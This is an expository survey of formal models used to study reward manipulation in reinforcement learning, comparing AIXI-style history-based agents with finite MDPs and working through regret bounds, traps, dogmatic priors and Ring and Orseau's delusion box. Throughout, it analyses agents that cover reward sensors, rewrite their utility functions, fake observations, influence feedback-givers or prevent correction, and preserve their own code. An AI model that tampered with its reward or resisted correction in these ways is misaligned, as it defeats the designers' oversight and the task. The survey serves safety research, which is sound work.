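# History-based universal agents and finite Markov decision processes as models for studying reward manipulation

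## Two ways to model an agent and its world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designer builds a reward-seeking agent and a reward process, rather than specifying the desired behaviour directly. The reward process consists of sensors, a program that turns their readings into a number, and often some way for a person to correct that program. The number should be high when the agent does its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent that can act on the world may also be able to act on the reward process, and once it does, a high reward is no longer evidence that it did the task well. The term "reward manipulation" covers any such behaviour, whether the agent interferes with a sensor, the program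 that reads it, or its own code.

Theorists have studied reward manipulation in two kinds of formal model, which share most of their parts. In a finite Markov decision process (MDP), the designer lists in advance every state the world can be in. A history-based model has no such list, and the agent conditions on everything it has done and seen. The best-known history-based agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

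### Actions, percepts and value

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward. The history before step $t$ is the whole record so far, $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ is the probability of each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ is the matching rule for percepts, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$. Multiplied together, step by step, the two rules give the probability of any history:

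$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$$

The percept at each step may depend on any earlier action but not on later ones. Veness, Ng and colleagues call this constraint the chronological condition in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010).

An agent that wants as much reward as possible over an endless future faces a technical problem, because the sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount function, a sequence of weights $\gamma_t \ge 0$ with a finite total, so that later rewards count for less. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the weight remaining from step $t$ onwards. The value of a policy is then the discounted reward that it can expect, given the history:

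$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

This is the definition in Leike (2016), *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that presents both models in one notation. Leike assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values in the same range. The most common choice of weights is geometric, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, with a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps account for 99 per cent of the remaining weight, so the agent looks about 44 steps ahead.

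Value also has a step-by-step form, the Bellman equation, in which the value now is an average over the next action and percept:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}) \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V^\pi_\nu(h_{1:t})}{\Gamma_t}$$

An optimal policy attains the highest possible value after every history, including histories it would never produce. It maximises only the reward received, $r_t$, and the formula has no term for whether the agent did the task.

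### MDP, POMDP and history-based environment

An environment is an MDP if the last observation and the current action settle the probabilities of the next percept, so that the rest of the history adds nothing:

$$\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1} a_t)$$

Observations with this property are called states. An MDP is usually written with a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, and a reward function $R(s)$. A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions.

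Everitt and colleagues list the assumptions behind a finite Markov decision process (MDP). Time comes in steps, with a well-defined state and action at each; the agent chooses its actions freely; the next state depends only on the present state and action; and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. They consider these assumptions mild. For an agent acting in the real world, they suggest, the state could be that of the entire universe as physics conceives it, and the finite sets of states and actions can be as large as one likes. This is a fair defence of using an MDP to describe the world, but a weaker defence of expecting an agent to learn one. No agent will visit the same state of the universe twice, and, as Leike points out, learning algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting every state many times.

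A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, hides the state. The world still moves from state to state by $T$, starting from $s_0$, but the agent receives only a percept, which depends on the state through a distribution $O(e \mid s)$. The probability of a run of percepts is a sum over all the hidden paths that could have produced it:

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_t}\ \prod_{k=1}^{t} O(e_k \mid s_k)\,T(s_k \mid s_{k-1}, a_k)$$

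The double bar marks the actions as inputs that the environment responds to but does not predict. In a POMDP, the agent needs memory. Leike gives the example of a supermarket shopper who cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember them.

A history-based environment is any rule $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$, with no Markov assumption. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that theorists drop this simplifying assumption because they want agents that can succeed across a vast array of environments, and such agents cannot count on the Markov property.

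Every MDP is a POMDP in which the percept reveals the state. Every POMDP is a history-based environment, because dividing the probability of the first $t$ percepts by the probability of the first $t-1$ gives the probability of the next percept given the history. With finitely many states, both inclusions are strict. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp two steps later and changes nothing visible in between. The last observation does not predict the lamp, so this environment is not an MDP, but a POMDP with a few hidden states describes it exactly. Now suppose that the agent receives a reward whenever it has pressed a left and a right button equally often since the start. This simple rule needs an unlimited counter, so no POMDP with finitely many states can describe it.

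The containment also holds in reverse. Leike notes that a POMDP can reproduce any environment if the modeller uses the set of all histories as its states. The agent remembers its own history, so it always knows which state it is in, and the history-based setting differs from a finite MDP essentially in the number of states. But because a history only grows, no state ever recurs, and an algorithm that learns from repeat visits to a state has none to learn from.

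Work on MDPs often also assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that an agent can get from any state back to any other and so recover from its mistakes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) explains that general reinforcement learning drops both this assumption and the Markov property. The two assumptions are logically separate, since even a two-state MDP can contain a trap, from which the agent cannot recover, and a history-based environment can have none. When a result holds in one setting and fails in the other, the difference may therefore be due to traps rather than the Markov property.

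### AIXI

An agent that knows its environment has only to plan. AIXI is a definition of what to do without that knowledge. It replaces the unknown environment by a weighted average of all the environments that a computer program could generate:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so simpler environments start with more weight. An environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then rescales the weights. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture.

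Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, for a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and without discounting. At step $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer that takes a program $q$ and a list of actions and prints percepts. The last sum runs over every program that reproduces both the percepts so far and one particular future, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length. The agent learns only by permanently excluding programs that contradict the history. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones. The bracket holds the reward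 that the agent would collect in that future.

The rest is planning, in which a sum averages over the possible percepts at each future step and a maximum selects the action. The sums and maxima must alternate in time order because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action and can adapt to it. A chess program similarly alternates between its own best move and the opponent's best reply, but here the agent averages over the possible percepts instead of assuming the worst one. The tree of possibilities grows fast. With two actions, two percepts and 20 steps, it has about a trillion branches.

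AIXI is also incomputable, which is a greater difficulty than the size of the tree. The sum over programs is infinite, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a given program will ever print the required percepts. Hutter described the version above as limit-computable, meaning that there is an algorithm whose answer eventually settles on the right action, though it gives no indication of when it has done so. For a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, could place the exact agent only one level higher in the hierarchy of incomputable problems. For an infinite horizon and the original definition of value, they proved that it is not limit-computable. Ties are part of the difficulty, because telling whether two actions have exactly equal value can be harder than estimating either value. The agent is limit-computable if it may choose any action within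 some small $\varepsilon$ of the best and value is defined recursively as above.

Although nobody can build AIXI, Hutter argues that it is worth studying because a complete definition turns loose questions into mathematical ones. One of his questions is whether AIXI would hack its own reward system. He guessed that it likely would not, since an agent that did so would die early and lose reward in the long run, and he referred readers to a formal treatment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. AIXI is also useful for studying manipulation because its reasoning power is unlimited. Leike wrote in 2016 that the learning algorithms of the day did not tamper with their rewards because they were not smart enough to understand their own architecture. That explanation cannot apply to AIXI, so if an agent with unlimited reasoning power leaves its reward alone, the reason is its design. AIXI also provides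 a standard for comparing agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, which measures intelligence by averaging an agent's reward over all computable environments, and adds that neither the agent nor the score is computable.

There are also reasons for caution about AIXI. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the paper that introduced the agent, Hutter treats the mixture as depending only slightly on the choice of universal computer, but Leike later proved that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Leike regards AIXI as an abstract description of what a very capable learner does, not a recipe for building one. Veness and colleagues built a working approximation, but Leike reports that by 2016 systems based on neural networks easily outperformed such approximations. AIXI is also modelled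 as separate from its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is running him.

### A testbed and a running example

Here, a testbed is a model in which one can prove or measure whether an agent design manipulates its reward. It must include an action that manipulates the reward, and it must distinguish the true reward, which is what the designer wants scored, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A standard MDP has only one reward function, so it cannot represent a difference between the two. Given both rewards and a precise definition of the agent, one can work out which action the agent prefers or observe it in a simulation.

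For example, a robot can work and receive a reward of 0.6 per step, or it can cover its reward sensor, which then reads 1. While the sensor is covered, the robot does nothing useful, and the designer would score each step 0. To go back to work, the robot first removes the cover.

As an MDP this has two states, *open* and *covered*, and two actions, *work* and *cover*. From either state, *work* leads to *open* and *cover* leads to *covered*, with certainty. The observed reward is 0.6 in *open* and 1 in *covered*. The true reward is a second function on the same states, 0.6 and 0. (A corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, has this form: a finite MDP with an added function that turns true reward into observed reward, state by state.)

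As a rule over histories there are no states to name. The percept is the reward alone, with a blank observation, and the rule is

$$\nu(r_t = 0.6 \mid h_{<t}\,\textit{work}) = 1, \qquad \nu(r_t = 1 \mid h_{<t}\,\textit{cover}) = 1$$

This rule depends only on the latest action, but another rule could depend on earlier actions too. If the cover jammed on first use, for example, the reward would be 1 whenever *cover* occurred anywhere in the history, and 0.6 otherwise. An agent such as AIXI begins with both rules in its mixture, along with others in which covering gives a reward of 1 for a hundred steps and 0 afterwards. The designer of the two-state MDP ruled out all of those alternatives when she chose the states. The MDP also gave her an obvious place to write down the true reward, which the history-based description lacks. In this example the true reward can be inferred from the robot's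 actions, but when a history doesn't determine what happened in the world, no function of the history can recover the true reward.

### Three kinds of manipulation

The robot with the cover changes its input, so the program that computes reward is intact but receives false information. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this with a function $d_s$ that depends on the state of the world. The agent receives $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $\check r$ is the reward before any interference. If the sensor is unaltered, $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. If the sensor has been altered to always report 1, $d_s(\check r) = 1$ for every $\check r$. The general form of this idea is the delusion box, a device through which an agent can rewrite everything it perceives.

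The robot could instead leave the sensor alone and change the reward function, the program that turns readings into reward. Everitt and colleagues write the reward as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ is the program in use at step $t$, and let actions alter $\Theta_t$. Many reward functions are learned from human feedback, so an agent can also change them without editing code, by influencing the people who give the feedback or by preventing a correction.

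The robot could also change itself. In the self-modification model of Everitt, Filan and colleagues, every action combines an ordinary act in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. A utility function scores histories directly, and reward is the special case in which the score is the last number received. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

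Both models can describe the first two kinds using their existing parts, by adding states or choosing a different rule for percepts. The third kind does not fit the basic cycle of action and percept, in which the environment affects the agent only through percepts and nothing can modify the policy. Describing it requires an embedded agent, one that is part of its environment and that the environment can change.

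The classification of a case of reward manipulation depends partly on where the modeller sets the agent's boundary. The chess player's edit to its utility function changes the agent if that function is part of the agent, but changes the reward function if the same code runs on a separate computer. Everitt and colleagues count overwriting the reward program's output as tampering with the reward function, although to the agent it looks the same as a covered sensor.

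The older word for much of this is wireheading. It comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's reward centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat. Authors differ in how broadly they use the word. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses it for action sequences that physically replace the objective function. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) limits it to rewriting the reward function's source code, and lists tampering with inputs and tampering with feedback separately. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of history-based agents, applies it to an agent that takes control of its reward signal, its sensors or both. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as the part of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how rewards are computed or observed. A workable definition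 between the narrow and broad uses is raising the reward signal by interfering with what produces or carries it, instead of doing the task. By that definition, a robot that pushes the same box back and forth past a working counter is not wireheading, because it exploits a badly chosen score without interfering with the counter.

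## What can be proved about learning in each setting

Whether a robot covers its reward sensor depends partly on whether it learns that doing so increases its reward. For finite MDPs, theorists can bound how much reward a learner loses while learning such facts. Their results for history-based environments are weaker, and some of the theorems they hoped to prove are false.

### Regret bounds in finite MDPs

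Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than the best policy that knows the environment. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) defines regret after $T$ steps as $T\rho^*$ minus the reward collected, where $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward that any policy achieves. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per step shrinks to zero. A designer worried about manipulation would measure regret in true reward, but the learning results below all concern observed reward.

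Their bound depends on how easily the agent can get around. The diameter of an MDP is

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\big],$$

the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for that trip. An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating. The robot with the removable cover has a diameter of 1, because one action takes it from *open* to *covered* and one takes it back. Ergodicity is a related condition that authors define differently. For Jaksch and colleagues, an MDP is ergodic if every policy eventually reaches every state. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, asks only for some policy that visits every state infinitely often, which in a finite MDP amounts to a finite diameter.

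The algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, UCRL2, counts how often it has tried each action in each state. From these counts it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities, with a margin of error around each estimate. It then picks, from all the MDPs within those margins, the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for it until the count for some state and action has doubled. If the optimistic guess is right, the agent earns what it hoped for. If it is wrong, the agent visits the states it was wrong about and corrects its estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret in an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions is at most

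$$34\,D\,S\,\sqrt{A\,T \log(T/\delta)}.$$

A rough calculation explains this form. After $n$ trials of an action in a state, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is about $\sqrt{S/n}$. A mistake can take $D$ steps to repair, so the $n$-th trial adds about $D\sqrt{S/n}$ to the regret. Summing over $T$ steps spread across $SA$ state-action pairs gives about $DS\sqrt{AT}$. The argument depends on $n$ growing, which happens only because the agent keeps returning to the same states. No algorithm can do very much better, since for every learner there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided that $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$ are not too small.

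For the robot, with 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 0.39 per step after a million steps and 0.005 per step after ten billion. The constants are loose, so a real run should need far fewer steps. The robot loses 0.4 in observed reward for each step it works, so the bound guarantees that it learns to cover its sensor and that, after ten billion steps, it has worked at most about 1.2 per cent of the time.

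### Histories and traps

If each history counts as a state, no state recurs, so UCRL2's confidence intervals never shrink. Its regret bound also gives no guarantee, because it grows with the number of states $S$ and the diameter. With two actions and two percepts, there are $4^t$ histories of length $t$, so $S$ has no limit. The diameter is infinite because no action leads back to a shorter history.

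An agent can learn without recurrence if the environment has some other structure. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces MDP states with histories. It acknowledges the objection that learning needs structure or repeatability, and considers agents that sort all histories into a finite set of internal states. AIXI relies instead on the environment being computable. It tests every program in its mixture against each percept, so what it observes after one history also informs its predictions about histories it has never encountered.

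Traps are harder to get around. Consider two versions of the robot's world in which the cover jams permanently on first use. Working pays 0.6 in both. In the *stuck-high* world, the jammed sensor reads 1 forever, and in the *stuck-low* world it reads 0 forever. As long as the robot works, it sees exactly the same percepts in either world, so the probability $p$ that it ever uses the cover must also be the same. Its long-run expected regret per step is then

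$$0.4\,(1-p) \ \text{ in stuck-high}, \qquad 0.6\,p \ \text{ in stuck-low}.$$

The regret vanishes in *stuck-high* only if $p = 1$ and in *stuck-low* only if $p = 0$, so no learner can achieve both. The best compromise, $p = 0.4$, loses 0.24 per step in each world. The robot can identify its world from the first reading after the cover jams, but by then it can no longer use that information. If it could remove the cover, it could identify its world with one trial and lose at most 0.6 in total.

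Each of these worlds is a two-state MDP with an infinite diameter, so the failure does not depend on long histories. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) likewise identifies traps as the source of difficulty when the class of possible environments is countable. It looks for conditions that allow learning beyond MDPs and POMDPs, even when the environment depends on the distant past. One condition, recoverability, means that no finite run of actions lowers the best achievable long-run average reward. Recoverability alone is not enough for an agent to identify the best behaviour, so the paper also studies value-stability.

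### What is known about AIXI

Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its value converges to the optimal value in every environment in the class. His main positive result is that if any such policy exists, then every Bayesian agent that maximises value in a weighted mixture of those environments, as AIXI does, is also self-optimising.

The proof is short for average reward. Let $w_\nu$ be the weight of environment $\nu$, and let $\Delta_\nu$ be the amount by which some rival policy falls short of optimal there. The Bayesian agent maximises the weighted average of value, so its own weighted average shortfall cannot exceed the rival's. In the true environment $\mu$ this gives

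$$V^*_\mu - V^{\text{Bayes}}_\mu \;\le\; \frac{1}{w_\mu} \sum_\nu w_\nu \Delta_\nu .$$

If the rival's average shortfall per step goes to zero in every environment, so does the right-hand side divided by the number of steps. The factor $1/w_\mu$ can be large, because an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight $w_\mu$ of about one in a million.

Finite ergodic MDPs meet the condition. Hutter shows this with a policy that acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps and then follows the best policy for its estimates, so the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$. With discounting, the proof also requires the agent to look further and further ahead as it ages, which happens with weights of $1/k^2$ but not with geometric weights. For an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps always carry about 99% of the weight, so the reward lost during a long spell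 of exploration never becomes a small part of the discounted total.

The class of all computable environments, over which AIXI averages, does not meet the condition. It contains both *stuck-high* and *stuck-low*, and no policy does well in both. Hutter had still conjectured that AIXI would act optimally on average in the limit. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, so a better prior would not make the conjecture true. Such an agent learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn the value of actions it does not take.

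Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far this can go. Take any computable policy, such as "always work", and build an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy but pays 0 forever once it deviates. Call this environment $\nu$ and give the agent the new mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

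While the agent works, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\nu$ keeps about ten times the weight of $\xi$. The agent values covering the sensor at no more than $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09, and continues working as long as it expects more than 0.1 from work. This is called a dogmatic prior. A different dogmatic prior would make the agent cover its sensor from the first step and never try working. AIXI's definition alone therefore does not determine whether it manipulates its reward, even in a world with no traps.

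Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the universal computer behind the prior to be close to a standard one does not help much, because someone must still choose the standard computer. The requirement also excludes little, since with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the dogmatic computer can run any program for the ordinary one with four extra bits. Leike later added a prior that stops AIXI*tl*, a computable variant with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

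The same paper undermines two other senses in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal. AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score only if the score and the agent use the same universal computer, and with a dogmatic prior it can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but every policy has this property. If a rival policy acts differently from policy $\pi$ after some history, then it does worse than $\pi$ in an environment that produces that history and then gives reward 1 forever for $\pi$'s action and 0 forever for any other.

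These failures depend on environments where a single action can reduce the agent's reward forever. No ergodic MDP is like this, and Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent whose horizon grows without limit becomes optimal in that class.

### Weaker forms of optimality

Lattimore and Hutter proposed two standards that depend only on an agent's long-run performance. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes provided they become rare.

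They proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments if the discount function is computable. In an environment where *up* always pays ½ and *down* pays 0, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing long runs of *down*. Now change the environment so that a sufficiently long run of *down* unlocks a reward of 1 for every further *down*. The agent never plays such a run, so its observations are the same as before, and it keeps falling at least ¼ short of the optimal value. With geometric discounting, some deterministic policy meets the weak standard, but no computable one does. For some other discount functions, no deterministic policy meets it.

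Randomised exploration overcomes the first of these limits. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, if its horizon is bounded. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling as another remedy for AIXI. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again.

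But an agent can meet these standards even after a disaster, because they compare it with the best policy from its current position. Regret compares it with the best policy from the start. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent stuck in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because nothing it could do there would be better. The jammed cover makes the problem worse, because the standard requires the agent to risk such a trap. In *stuck-high*, an agent that only works falls 0.4 short of optimal at every step, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually use the cover. It cannot tell the two worlds apart beforehand, so it must also use the cover in *stuck-low*, where it then earns 0 forever and still meets the standard. A Bayesian agent that never used the cover would fail the standard but might be the more sensible design.

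### A universal agent without a world model

In February 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) added a model-free agent, AIQI, to this list. Kim and Lee observe that all earlier agents with optimality proofs in the general setting were model-based, meaning that they infer an explicit model of the environment and use it to choose actions. AIQI predicts only the total discounted reward that will follow each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

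AIQI learns by comparing its past predictions with the rewards that followed. Because it has to wait for those rewards, it runs $N$ predictors in rotation, each responsible for every $N$-th step. Kim and Lee prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some choice of parameters ensures that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, their conditions allow at most one random choice per thousand steps and require summing rewards over 66 steps, rounding the totals to a thousandth, and running 104 predictors. Unlike the bound for UCRL2, the proof sets no limit on how many steps the agent needs to get this close to optimal.

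The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that the hypotheses AIQI starts with include the correct one. This is demanding because the reward that follows an action depends on what AIQI does next, which depends on its predictions, so the correct hypothesis has to describe AIQI itself. Kim and Lee satisfy the assumption with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. They also assume geometric or faster discounting.

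If AIQI learns from a history that another policy produced, it learns the value of actions under that policy, so it can fail to become optimal even where AIXI would succeed. AIQI also does not avoid traps. With the settings above and two actions, it uses the jamming cover with a probability of at least 0.0005 at each step, so it will do so within about 2,000 steps on average. In *stuck-low* it then earns 0 forever, and the theorem still holds.

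### Consequences for results about reward manipulation

In a communicating MDP, one can prove how a robot that starts in complete ignorance behaves after learning. A researcher can then change the problem, for instance by adding feedback about the true reward of states the robot is not in, and ask how much true reward it still loses. An argument about AIXI usually needs an additional premise. Some priors can keep AIXI from ever trying the cover, so anyone who argues that it would prefer the cover has to assume that it already knows what the cover does. Ring and Orseau make this kind of assumption when they suppose that their agents have already explored.

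The finite-MDP theorems are also limited, because a bound that requires a finite diameter applies only when the agent can undo whatever it does to its reward. Such a bound does not apply to a robot that welds its cover shut or permanently locks out the only person who can correct it.

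## Arguments about universal agents that control their own inputs

The best-known argument that a universal agent would manipulate its reward comes from Ring and Orseau (2011). *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* assumes that an agent has explored enough to believe it can rewrite its own inputs, then works out what it would do. It does not address how the agent learns this. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not use that channel to train it. Ring and Orseau formalized the idea and extended it to agents that seek something other than reward.

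### The delusion box

The model splits the world into an inner environment, where the agent's task lies, and a delusion box that stands between this environment and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that turns observations into observations. "Observation" here means everything the agent receives, including any reward, so it corresponds to the whole percept. The agent writes the program itself. Each action is a pair $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, in which $a^e_t$ goes to the inner environment and $d_t$ goes to the box. At the start the box runs the identity function, which changes nothing. The inner environment has no access to $d_t$, so it cannot respond to the agent's choice of program.

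The robot with the removable cover has a crude delusion box that can run only one program, "always report 1", and the robot has to stop working to run it. An agent with a full delusion box can work and fake its reward in the same step. But once the box reports 1 at every step, all inner actions have the same value, and the agent has no reason to prefer useful ones. Ring and Orseau break ties alphabetically, so whether their agent did its job would depend on the actions' labels. This reasoning assumes that nothing in the inner environment can harm the agent. If the environment can overwrite the agent's code, they argue, the reward-seeking agent comes to behave like a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep that code unchanged.

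A delusion box can alter the whole observation, including the camera images, so it also threatens agents that receive no reward and pursue a goal defined by what they see. If an agent could corrupt only its reward, the designer could ignore the reward and score the images instead, since these would still show whether the robot had done its work.

A reward seeker can overwrite only its reward and leave the images unchanged, so it still sees what is happening around it. An agent whose score depends on the images has to replace them, and it can then no longer see its surroundings. Ring and Orseau compare using the box to human drug use. They find the agents that lose sight of their surroundings closer to the human case, because the reward seeker can still reason and receive information.

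### Four agents and the box

All four agents in the paper follow one template. A utility function $u(h)$ scores each history, and a horizon function weights the score at each future step. Each agent predicts with a prior $\rho$ over programs, and $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs that are consistent with history $h$. The reward-seeking agent is AIXI if it uses AIXI's prior.

| Agent | Utility after history $h$ | Weight at step $t$ on a later step $k$ |
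|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for the next $m$ steps, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$ |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest input correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for the next $m$ steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 for the step exactly $m$ ahead, otherwise 0 |

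Each agent also has an informed variant, which knows the true environment and uses that knowledge to forecast what its actions will lead to.

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of a delusion box, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects per step if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box pays 1 per step if there is one and at worst 0 if there is not, so the expected reward per step is at least $P$. Leaving the box alone pays $r$ if there is one and at most 1 if there is not, so the expected reward is at most $Pr + (1-P)$. The agent must therefore use the box once

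$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \qquad \text{that is, once} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The robot earns 0.6 per step by working, so its threshold is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71. The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that otherwise earns nothing and about 0.91 for one that earns 0.9. An agent that already receives the maximum reward has nothing to gain, so no probability meets the condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the derivation assumes the worst case for a failed attempt, where trying to use a box that does not exist gives a reward of 0 and anything else gives 1. Milder assumptions give much lower thresholds. If, in a world with no box, the robot gets 0.6 by working normally and 0.5 if it also wastes effort on a useless program, it prefers to use the box when $0.4P > 0.1(1-P)$, so at any probability above 0.2. If instead the rewards stay as they were, but the agent looks 100 steps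 ahead and gives up after one failed step, the attempt gains 40 if the box exists and loses 1 if it does not, so a probability of about 0.024 is enough. The threshold of 0.71 applies only if the agent permanently loses all reward after a failed attempt.

Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will use the box as well. Suppose its goal is to see the view from a mountain top $\ell$ steps away, and $n$ faked observations would satisfy its utility function. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent uses the box if $P > 2^{\,n-\ell}$. If the climb takes 12 steps and the fake takes 2, $P$ need only exceed about one in a thousand. If the fake takes as long as the climb, the agent has no motive to use the box. The argument therefore depends on this halving. Without it, an agent certain to reach the summit would gain nothing from the fake, and would risk its goal if it doubted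 at all that the box existed.

The prediction-seeking agent aims to predict its inputs, and according to Statement 3 it will program the box to make them predictable. Ring and Orseau argue for this by bounding the number of errors a predictor makes. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining prior weight, so a predictor in a world of weight $\rho(q)$ makes at most about $\log_2(1/\rho(q))$ errors. Suppose the worlds with a box have total weight $2^{-10}$ and the true world has weight $2^{-1000}$. On their account, the agent needs about ten errors to become convinced that there is a box, and about a thousand to learn the inner environment in full. Once convinced, it programs the box to give a constant output and avoids the remaining errors.

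This is the weakest of the four arguments. An error about the weather in the inner environment rules out both worlds with a box and worlds without one, so the agent may make ten errors and learn nothing about the box. The benefit of the box is also temporary, because an agent that has learned its world completely can predict it perfectly without the box.

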